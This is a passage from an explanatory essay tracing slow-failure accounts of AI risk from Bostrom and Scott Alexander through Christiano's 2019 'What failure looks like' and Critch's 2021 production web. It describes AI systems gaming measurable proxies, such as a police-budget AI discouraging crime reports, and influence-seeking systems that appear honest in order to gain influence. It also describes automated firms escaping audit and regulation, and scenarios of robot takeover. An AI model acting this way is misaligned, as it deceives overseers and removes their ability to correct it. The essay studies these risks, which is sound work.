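# What the 2025 gradual disempowerment arguments added to the slow-failure accounts of 2019 to 2021

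## Slow-failure accounts of AI risk and how to tell a new argument from an old one

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad ways humans could lose control of their future to it. In a takeover, AI systems seize control by force, deception or both. In a slow-failure account, control passes to machines over years without anyone seizing power, through many ordinary decisions such as a firm automating its purchasing or a ministry buying software that drafts its regulations.

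The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an example of sudden failure. People ask a machine far more intelligent than any human to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. The builders made one mistake about the machine's goal, and its intellectual advantage gave it the power to pursue that goal with disastrous results.

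A slow-failure account does not require a hostile AI system that acts abruptly. Suppose that software comes to make better investment and purchasing decisions than managers do. Companies that hand these decisions to software then take business from companies that leave them to managers. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and there may be no single system that anyone could have tested or switched off in time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most work on catastrophic AI risk has focused on deliberate misuse and abrupt action by hostile systems. Methods for keeping an AI system honest, or for testing whether it has dangerous abilities, come from that work.

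### Three terms and three texts

*Intent alignment* means that an AI system is trying to do what its user or operator wants. A taxi driver who takes a wrong turn on the way to the passenger's address still has the right intent, unlike one who takes a longer route to raise the fare. An intent-aligned system may still fail at what it is trying to do, and what its user wants may be bad for other people.

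A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something people want. Reported crime is a proxy for actual crime. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing burglaries, or by making the reporting process so tedious that victims give up.

*Multipolar* describes a world in which many AI systems, firms or states hold power, as opposed to a *unipolar* world, in which only one does. A multipolar world can go wrong quickly as well as slowly, so "multipolar" does not mean "slow".

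On 17 March 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* on the web forum LessWrong. It describes an economy in which AI systems get better at pursuing measurable proxies for what people want, while human reasoning loses its power to steer events. Some of these systems come to seek influence.

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the main story, a "production web" of automated companies trades until it no longer needs humans. Critch calls the kind of process behind it a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out each step.

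In the third text, a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that the economy, culture and states serve people largely because they depend on people's labour and thought, and that AI could end this dependence.

These texts use "alignment" in different senses, and a reader who misses this will see disagreements where there are none. Christiano presents the problems he described in 2019 as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" alone to mean the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to whole economies as well as to software. In their example, farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, maintain a supply chain that gives customers the coffee they want, and customers have money to spend mainly because they can also do useful work. The coffee trade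 is fairly well aligned in this sense, though nobody designed it to be. AI systems could weaken that alignment even if they obeyed their owners perfectly.

All three texts acknowledge earlier work. Christiano writes, "None of the concerns in this post are novel." Critch lists forerunners, including a blog essay on an economy without humans. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano, the same essay, a book on copied minds and a paper on the economics of machine labour.

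### Forerunners, 2002 to early 2019

Bostrom's 2002 paper covers slow disasters as well as sudden ones. It sorts the disasters that could end or permanently cripple humanity's prospects into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared. In an appendix, Bostrom reasons that evolution would run much faster among machine minds than among humans, because machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones, and those who spend resources on them ("hobbyists", in the paper) would fall behind those who do not.

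How far the hobbyists fall behind depends on property rights. If these are nearly perfect, the hobbyists keep what they own while their share of the total shrinks. Otherwise they lose their possessions too and eventually die out. Bostrom called these the relative and absolute senses of "outcompeted", a distinction that reappears in the 2025 arguments as relative and absolute disempowerment. A society could protect the hobbyists, for instance by taxing everyone else, but societies that didn't would outgrow it, so the policy might need a single world authority. Bostrom sets this in a remote future, with cosmic colonisation in the background, and writes little about present institutions.

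*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, described "multipolar traps", in which people compete for one thing, someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something else that everyone values, and the others must do the same or lose. One example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. However strong the competition, the plantation cannot let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying its coffee, and it cannot cut wages too far, or Ethiopians will stop working there. Competition protects both groups for as long as the plantation needs them. Once someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation loses that reason to treat its pickers well. People with no work to sell would soon have little money to spend, so they would no longer matter as customers either. The essay adds that democracy might also stop serving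 voters' interests as propaganda techniques improve.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described in detail a different future, in which emulations of human brains, or "ems", run on computers. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Hanson argued that once ems are cheap, they displace humans in most jobs while the economy doubles perhaps every few weeks. The book's contribution to the later debate is the idea of labour that people can copy like a file. Its workers remain recognisably human, though, and according to the publisher's summary, "it seems good to be an em" to most of them.

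*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) takes Hanson's fast-growing economy and removes the human-like minds. It follows a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first the company has an inventor who believes in progress, workers with families to support, a chief executive who wants a yacht and shareholders saving for retirement, and its batteries end up in the car of a mother who drives her child to football. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and software replaces the chief executive, which is good for profits. Next, an automated fund owns the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials. If the same happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated firms that supply other automated firms, and the economy keeps growing without serving any person.

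The same essay contains a serious objection to its own story. The earliest companies had to sell to humans, and later ones could sell to companies that sold to humans, so every chain of trade should end with a human buyer and every chain of ownership with a human investor. A closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that survive by selling to each other, would arise only by accident, since hardly anyone has a reason to pay for one. Alexander's best reply was that small mismatches might add up. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any consumer, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no consumer wants. Even so, in 2016 Alexander did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab" first.

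Economists had meanwhile begun to model the loss of wages formally. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017, cited by Kulveit and colleagues as 2018), Korinek and Stiglitz modelled a machine that perfectly substitutes for a human worker. In the short run, each extra machine adds to output but also makes labour less scarce, which shifts income from workers to the owners of other capital. In the long run, firms can manufacture labour like any other good, and the gains from progress go to the owners of whatever firms cannot make more of, such as land. A government can tax land without reducing its supply, so in principle it can leave everyone better off.

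A second model allows for taxes that do some economic damage. A worker's income there is I = w + τK(τ), the wage w plus the proceeds of a tax at rate τ on the capital stock K. Longer patents encourage more machines, which push w down. The tax can make up the loss as long as K does not shrink too much when τ rises. Korinek and Stiglitz consider superhuman machines with goals of their own only in a final section, which they admit is speculative. Such machines might take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. The reassuring results depend on a government that is willing to collect the tax and give the proceeds to workers. Korinek and Stiglitz left out the politics, which they called "maybe even more difficult" than the economics, and a theory of why states look after their citizens would add something there.

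The last forerunner, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), came out on 11 February 2019, five weeks before Christiano's post. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. A technology can also change the incentives around it so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices, which they called structural risk. The sign of a structural risk is that replacing one decision-maker with a better one leaves the danger about the same. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, in part because they felt pressure to impress a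 new chief executive. Other examples concern nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention labour displacement only briefly and do not claim that humans would lose control permanently.

### Five ways in which an argument can be new

The 2025 gradual disempowerment arguments have so many forerunners that people disagree about whether they were new. The question is easier to answer in parts, because an argument can be new in its mechanism, its explanation, its scope, its evidence or only its name.

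A new *mechanism* is a causal step that nobody had stated before. For example, one account of the First World War, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe use as an illustration, adds railways to the usual causes. On this account, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for caution in a crisis. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but a step can be new even if it turns out to be false.

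A new *explanation* shows why a known step happens, which is useful because it also shows the conditions under which the step will stop happening. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but chemists did not identify vitamin C until around 1930. Their discovery let people predict which other foods would work, and when lemon juice would fail because boiling had spoiled it.

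A change in *scope* applies an existing argument to new cases. Insurers had long known that people with fire insurance may take less care with candles, and economists later applied the same reasoning to banks that expect a government rescue. New *evidence* changes how much we should believe an argument without changing the argument itself. Einstein calculated in 1915 how much the sun's gravity should bend starlight, and British astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse. As for a new *name*, manufacturers were selling smaller packets at the old price well before anyone called it "shrinkflation". The word added no new facts, though it probably made the practice easier to complain about.

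Real cases can be hard to classify. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says in a footnote that structural risk is "essentially the same idea" as Critch's RAAP. That would make the 2021 term a new name for an existing idea. Critch thought RAAP added something, and noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the control loops that keep such processes going. The chief example is competitive pressure, which favours faster producers whoever they are and continues to do so after someone has reformed or closed one of them. Critch seems to be right. The avalanche comparison tells us that the slope matters more than the trigger, but the control loop is a new explanation in the terms above, because it gives a reason why the slope grows steep again after people have levelled it.

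Whether an argument counts as new also depends heavily on which earlier work it is compared with. A claim may be missing from Christiano and Critch and still be older than both. The 2014 example of a coffee-picking robot on a plantation already includes the claim that an employer who no longer needs the workers stops serving their interests, so that link predates the 2025 paper. The claim that the paper extended the link from one employer to whole states and cultures is about scope, and readers can check it against what earlier authors had written about states and cultures.

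## 2019: Christiano's economy of systems pursuing measurable proxies

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes what happens if companies and governments put AI systems to work everywhere without having solved intent alignment. In the comments, however, he wrote that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. When Wei Dai listed further dangers there, such as AI propaganda that drives everyone mad, Christiano replied that several of them were separate problems from intent alignment.

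Christiano also assumes that AI improves gradually enough for many organisations to adopt it before any system could seize control. He wrote that the faster progress is, the more his expectations resemble the familiar picture of one powerful system that surprises its makers. In Part I of his story, institutions that rely on AI drift away from what people want. In Part II, some of the AI systems turn out to seek influence, and human control ends abruptly.

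### Part I: getting what we can measure

Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try a hundred messages on voters like Bob and send him the one that works best. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can test that a hundred times, so Bob's adviser has to understand why a policy would turn out well.

In a reply, Christiano described machine learning as mostly trying many things and doing more of what works, or predicting which action will work and taking it. Both methods need quick, measurable feedback. They should therefore improve persuasion faster than advice, and raise people's wealth on paper faster than their real control over resources. Firms and ministries already prefer goals they can count, and Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that better optimisation strengthens that preference. Human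 discussion about the future, which now does much to steer society, then loses influence to trial-and-error methods.

People will try to harness these methods by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about, and the post describes how four such proxies fail. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the easiest way to keep up that appearance is to hide the problems from voters.

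Invented numbers make the police case easier to follow. A city has 10,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 80% of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of the police budget and scores the system on the number of reported burglaries.

| Stage (illustrative figures) | Actual burglaries | Share that victims report | Reported burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Better patrols | 7,000 | 80% | 5,600 |
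| Longer forms, unanswered phones | 7,000 | 60% | 4,200 |
| Patrol money goes into discouraging reports | 11,000 | 20% | 2,200 |

At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and actual and reported burglaries both fall by 30%. Then cheap prevention runs out. Spending another million pounds on patrols would stop 250 burglaries and so remove 200 reports, while spending it on making burglaries tedious to report would remove 1,400. Nobody told the system to deceive anyone, but it repeats whatever lowers the number of reports, so after trying both it chooses the second. Later it takes money from patrols as well. By the end, reported burglaries have fallen by almost three-quarters, while residents suffer 10% more burglaries than at the start.

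Something similar has happened without AI. American police departments used a system called CompStat to track crime and decide which officers to promote. According to *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke's source is a podcast. If the figures are right, crime still fell a lot, so New York resembles the middle rows of the table more than the last one.

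### When optimising a proxy does harm

Most proxies are imperfect, but many are still useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete proxy does damage. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

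Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best attainable state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they tell the machine to maximise those two. As it shifts resources, the total climbs from 16 to 20 and then falls. If diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero, both end at zero, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and a total of 14.1. The designers watch only the proxy, revenue plus engagement, which rises throughout from 2 to 14.1.

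Whenever a machine reaches the best state for its proxy, it has driven every attribute the proxy leaves out to its minimum. Otherwise, it could take a little more from one of those attributes and add it to one the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) thinks this second theorem proves less than it seems to, because it applies only if the neglected attributes can sink low enough, and it excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point. In Neth's example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and total value is x + y. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world began with 3 of each, its value has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each,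 its value has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though no beauty is left.

Neth therefore proposes a different condition for harm, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature outside the proxy is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's world. If it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Christiano's cases seem to meet this condition. It is hard to think of a rise in measured prosperity that would make up for voters having no true information about their government. But the result concerns only the long run, so it does not establish whether the harm would take two years or two hundred.

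The reasoning is much older than worries about AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it, and to economists' models of employers who can observe only part of what their employees do. This supports Christiano's statement that his concerns were not novel. Part I extends Goodhart's law to a whole economy and adds a claim about why people would be unable to repair the damage.

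### Why repairs fail

People often repair proxies. The city with the burglaries could survey residents about crime instead of relying on reports. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, things keep getting better if the person keeps updating the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. This requires a machine that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not interfere when they change its objective. Neth objects that somebody would also have to measure all those attributes, and people used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure. Neth's more modest policy is to stop the machine whenever life seems to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving and a machine that people can switch off.

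In Christiano's story, people lose these advantages one after another. For a while they notice each problem and patch the proxy. As the economy grows more complex, finding the right patch becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they give that job to AI too, and train it on some other measurable score. The sense of direction becomes unreliable because people are in fact getting richer, and well-informed people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Much of what they see resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. By the time they attempt large reforms, millions of systems are working against them because the reforms would lower those systems' scores.

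Christiano expects some countries to try to stop on their own and to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. If one country keeps human managers and officers while its neighbours automate, the neighbours' factories will produce more and their armies will improve faster. The cautious country will also look worse than it is, because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the systems elsewhere pursue. Christiano makes this argument in a single sentence and does not discuss an agreement among states to slow down together.

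Several commenters doubted that AI would make matters worse. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong. Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, using AI to improve their own reasoning. Jan Kulveit, later first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also offered reasons for "careful optimism". He suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and a complex model of the world, in which case proxies could capture them after all. All three replies depend on AI getting better at understanding what people want about as fast as it gets better at raising a score. Christiano gives a reason to expect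 a gap between the two but doesn't estimate its size.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training a model means searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Suppose one candidate program for preparing tax returns is trying to get the returns right, while another is trying to gain influence and understands that accurate returns will bring it more work. Both file perfect returns, so they score equally well and training may keep either. The second program is an influence-seeking system, which behaves well only as long as doing so brings it influence.

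Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One worry is that influence helps with a great many goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. It is more reassuring that training changes successful programs a little at a time, so a program might come to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. After that point, though, a little more influence-seeking may raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

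These systems would be hard to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to AI systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. The company could use other AI systems as inspectors, but if it trains them the same way, some of them may seek influence too. Christiano called this part of the story an instance of "optimization daemons", alignment researchers' existing term for unwanted goal-seeking processes that arise inside a search. Wei Dai suggested making the link more explicit so that readers would recognise the older idea.

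For a long time, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful. Now and then one would fail badly, for example when an automated company runs off with its investors' money. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to pay for an expensive solution.

The danger becomes acute once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before that point, people would probably shut down a system that misbehaved. Afterwards, a system may gain more from a general breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably start with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Suppose an attack closes a large port. The programs that route freight make mistakes because conditions are unlike any in their training, and the programs that order food and fuel respond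 badly to those mistakes. Frightened people make more mistakes. People rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Human control could also end without any visible disaster, for instance if generals give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Richard Ngo, another commenter, doubted this step. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another. The world probably could not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, he wrote, but that does not make it likely. Wei Dai answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague to distinguish a recoverable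 shock from an unrecoverable one, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano indeed does not say whether AI systems would need to control armies before recovery became impossible, or whether controlling power stations and supply chains would be enough.

### The exchange with Carl Shulman

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post misled readers into thinking no robot armies would seize control of the world. A Vox journalist had already summarised Part I as a story about human irrelevance and not quite extinction. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He also agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II.

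He was more hesitant about Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, for example by training them to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Things could still have gone badly wrong, but people would have to understand complicated facts that no video shows to see it. Shulman asked whether the systems might tamper with the cameras, and whether the robot armies would arrive after that. Christiano expected most such tampering to leave clues that a weaker AI could spot, at least for a long while. He then wrote, "I agree there is a robot takeover shortly later in objective time", because he expected technological progress to be extremely fast by then. He suggested the delay might be on the order of a year, depending on how early things went wrong.

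Christiano granted that Part I was misleading in this respect. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, perhaps nobody cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the most misleading part was the last sentence, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its present values as one weak force among many. He had concentrated on the period before the takeover because people could still do something then. Shulman doubted that this period could last. He argued that people whose AI was fairly well aligned would use it to improve the rest, while people who had lost the power to reverse their mistakes would then lose nearly everything.

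In Christiano's account, firms and governments might take years to hand over their decisions, but he did not expect a long, comfortable decline once humans had lost the ability to correct course. His figure of about a year is a guess in a comment, qualified with "perhaps", and not a forecast. It does fit how he later presented the danger, in a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023).

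### Whether Part I could become permanent

The pseudonymous writer grue_slinky, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, doubted that Part I was likely enough to worry about. In grue_slinky's view, people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He had a computer plan his diet with it, and the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for common sense. As the 2010s ended, grue_slinky also saw no sign of Part I happening, although machine learning was already widespread. He or she also questioned why measurability should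 matter more than the technology's other weaknesses, such as its need for enormous data sets.

Dantzig, however, could read the menu before he ate anything. A system that sets prices or sends out patrols acts before anyone checks its decisions, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than a menu that includes 500 gallons of vinegar. As an early sign, Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommendation algorithms make people's political views more extreme because extremists' clicks are easier to predict. If Russell is right, what Part I describes had already begun on a small scale, but the claim is contested. The question about measurability has a better answer, which is that training that works by raising a score will always need a score, even though larger models and more data may cure other weaknesses.

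Clarke's own worry was that the post did not explain why people could never fix the problem. AI systems do not kill everyone in Part I, so it describes a lasting catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it. Clarke suggested five reasons why they might not be able to. Anyone who gives up AI alone loses out to competitors, and those who profit from AI lobby against limits on it. Official statistics look excellent, so critics have little more than a feeling that something is wrong. People also forget how to manage without AI, since few would pay for medical or law schools once it did the work of doctors and lawyers. Finally, the systems may resist changes that would lower their scores.

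Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the tribes collectively lost the country. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the settlers broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. The parallel shows how a series of reasonable trades can end in a loss that nobody would have chosen. But the settlers had their own aims from the beginning, and Clarke's readers dispute whether AI systems would have such aims.

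Clarke left open how bad the resulting world would be, from slow extinction to a life better than today's in which human values have only a small influence on the future. Clarke thought Christiano had something like the milder world in mind, which is hard to reconcile with what Christiano had told Shulman.

Other readers objected that only the last of Clarke's five reasons could make the failure permanent. The rest explain why people would find it hard to give up AI, but people could correct it without giving it up. YouTube, for example, once recommended whatever would get the most clicks, and later kept the site open while changing its algorithm to learn from human feedback.

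Christiano came to a similar view. In about 2021 or 2022, a commenter called Mau replied to the original post with a quotation that Mau described as a more recent clarification from Christiano. It called catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a "subset/framing/whatever" of misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gather power that people do not want them to have, and said such power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. On this view, the police system in the example ruins the city for good only if it also stops the city from replacing it. Part I then describes how a takeover begins. A slow failure that lasts even though no AI system resists correction would need another explanation.

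## 2021: Critch's production web and his dispute with Christiano

Christiano's 2019 story begins with machines that pursue the wrong measure. In 2021, Andrew Critch described how competition among companies could lead to human extinction. He tells this story four times in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with different details each time, because he thought the details mattered less than what the versions have in common.

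### The production web

In version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies turn it into "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software manage their staff directly, and even settle quarrels. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep making decisions without it fall behind, so they automate too.

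Highly automated firms close deals faster and start to trade mostly with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join up with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. These firms form the production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

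Human oversight fails next. Banks are too slow for companies that negotiate at machine speed, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Antitrust law doesn't help because it depends on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

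Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

Alexander's essay on the ascended economy had raised the problem that every chain of trade should end with a human buyer. Critch's companies might well go on trading without any human customers, because their goals have changed. Each could loosely be described as maximising production in its sector, but its actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the software boom. Critch does not explain why the owners would end up with companies like these,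 and much of the later dispute was about that.

### What the other versions change

| Version | What firms automate first | Money and regulation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Firms leave the banks for digital currencies | Years |
| 1b | Engineering, with management later | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate and keep the firms as customers; governments demand detailed reports | Years |
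| 1d | Bargaining between businesses | Governments respond slowly because the results look so good | Little more than a year |

The authorities have a better chance in version 1c, where they require the companies and their banks to report what they spend and how it benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must loosen their own rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. This partly explains why the failure would be permanent, since many humans would defend the machines even if the machines never resisted.

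In version 1d, a company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to create organisations made up only of programs, which look for profitable deals, email the people involved and take a cut. By day 60 there are dozens of these organisations, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some run anonymous news sites that leak true information at convenient moments. One builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. Nearly everyone is delighted. Then three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and humans die out as before.

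In this fast version, armed drones also visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. This open coercion is close to a takeover, although several organisations share the power.

In all four versions, companies automate more and more, people lose control and humanity eventually disappears. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether firms abandon the banks or the banks automate. Critch considers this the main lesson. It is weak evidence, since the same person wrote all four endings, but the comparison does show which details the argument doesn't need. A harder test would be to change what all the versions share, such as the companies' opaque objectives or the assumption that faster producers always win. Against that assumption, one reader pointed out in the comments that large companies can stay inefficient for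 a long time and that customers may turn against automation.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because the others keep going if something distracts one walker, who then hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because the group still arrives if different people lead at different times. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade only that friend.

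Critch suspects that a process like this usually has a control loop behind it, meaning something that pushes events back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. In the production web, the control loop is competition. Suppose ten firms make the same machine parts, and one of them programs its software to consult people before any large deal. Those deals now take it a week, while its rivals close theirs in an hour, so it loses customers until it drops the rule or closes. If a regulator shuts down the most reckless firm, the other nine take its customers, and the fastest of them probably gets the most.

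This is why Critch expects that aligning or stopping single systems will not be enough. One approach is to try to give every AI system and company a strong preference against human extinction. Another is to try to reduce competitive pressure and help firms cooperate. Critch calls these approaches complementary and "arguably necessary". He offers no full solution, and he admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry. He thinks some agent-agnostic processes are useful, such as a proposed market in which private firms compete to supply better AI regulation.

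Critch's "flash war" applies the idea outside the economy. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons. In one variant, the systems retaliate automatically against any attack they detect. In the other, human officers have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In either variant, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. The officers make little difference because they do what the machine would have done. Better detectors would reduce the danger, but each country would still rely on threats of annihilation to prevent an attack.

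### Why would an aligned company abandon its owners?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments that the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants were plainly not pursuing their users' goals. If that was the cause, Kosoy saw no need for a new kind of technical research. Critch asked for a single decision that showed a system to be badly misaligned with its user, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it. Critics raised much the same objection as Kosoy's to the gradual disempowerment argument in 2025.

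Christiano looked through the story for such decisions. He accepted that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible. But at some point the shareholders would want to spend the proceeds, and he could not see why the company would refuse to hand them over. Competition selects for companies that produce a lot, but they need not value production for its own sake, just as a person can work hard to earn money for a family. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. And if food and oxygen were running out, he thought, aligned machines would surely work as hard to secure them as they worked to build factories.

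Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by exploiting customers who also own its shares. An investor who owns two competing companies may lose when one ruins the other. These conflicts between the share price and the shareholder's interests support Critch's story if AI systems pursue the share price. They are less of a problem if AI systems try to help the shareholder as a whole person, which is closer to what Christiano meant by alignment.

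Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. If 0.9999 is multiplied by itself a million times, the result is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), whereas 1 would stay at 1. A tiny flaw can therefore become a total failure if each decision preserves only 99.99% of the alignment left by the previous one and nobody repairs the loss. After 10,000 such decisions, 37% would be left.

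The calculation does not show that alignment really decays in this way. If each of a million separate decisions had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, a company would make about 100 bad decisions and 999,900 good ones. Even if the losses do build up, alignment never falls below 99% if people fully restore it after every hundred decisions. Critch acknowledged that a nearly aligned system might also correct itself, though he doubted this would work unless the system was already extremely close to perfect. The calculation is a good reason not to round 0.9999 up to 1, but whether the flaw grows depends on how often somebody checks the system.

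### Why the boards stop checking

Critch explained why boards would check less often. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its misunderstandings of what they want. These meetings slow the company down, and rival companies are cutting back on theirs, so the board tells the system to go ahead without them. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they reply, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to make a deal, and Critch suggested antitrust law as one obstacle.

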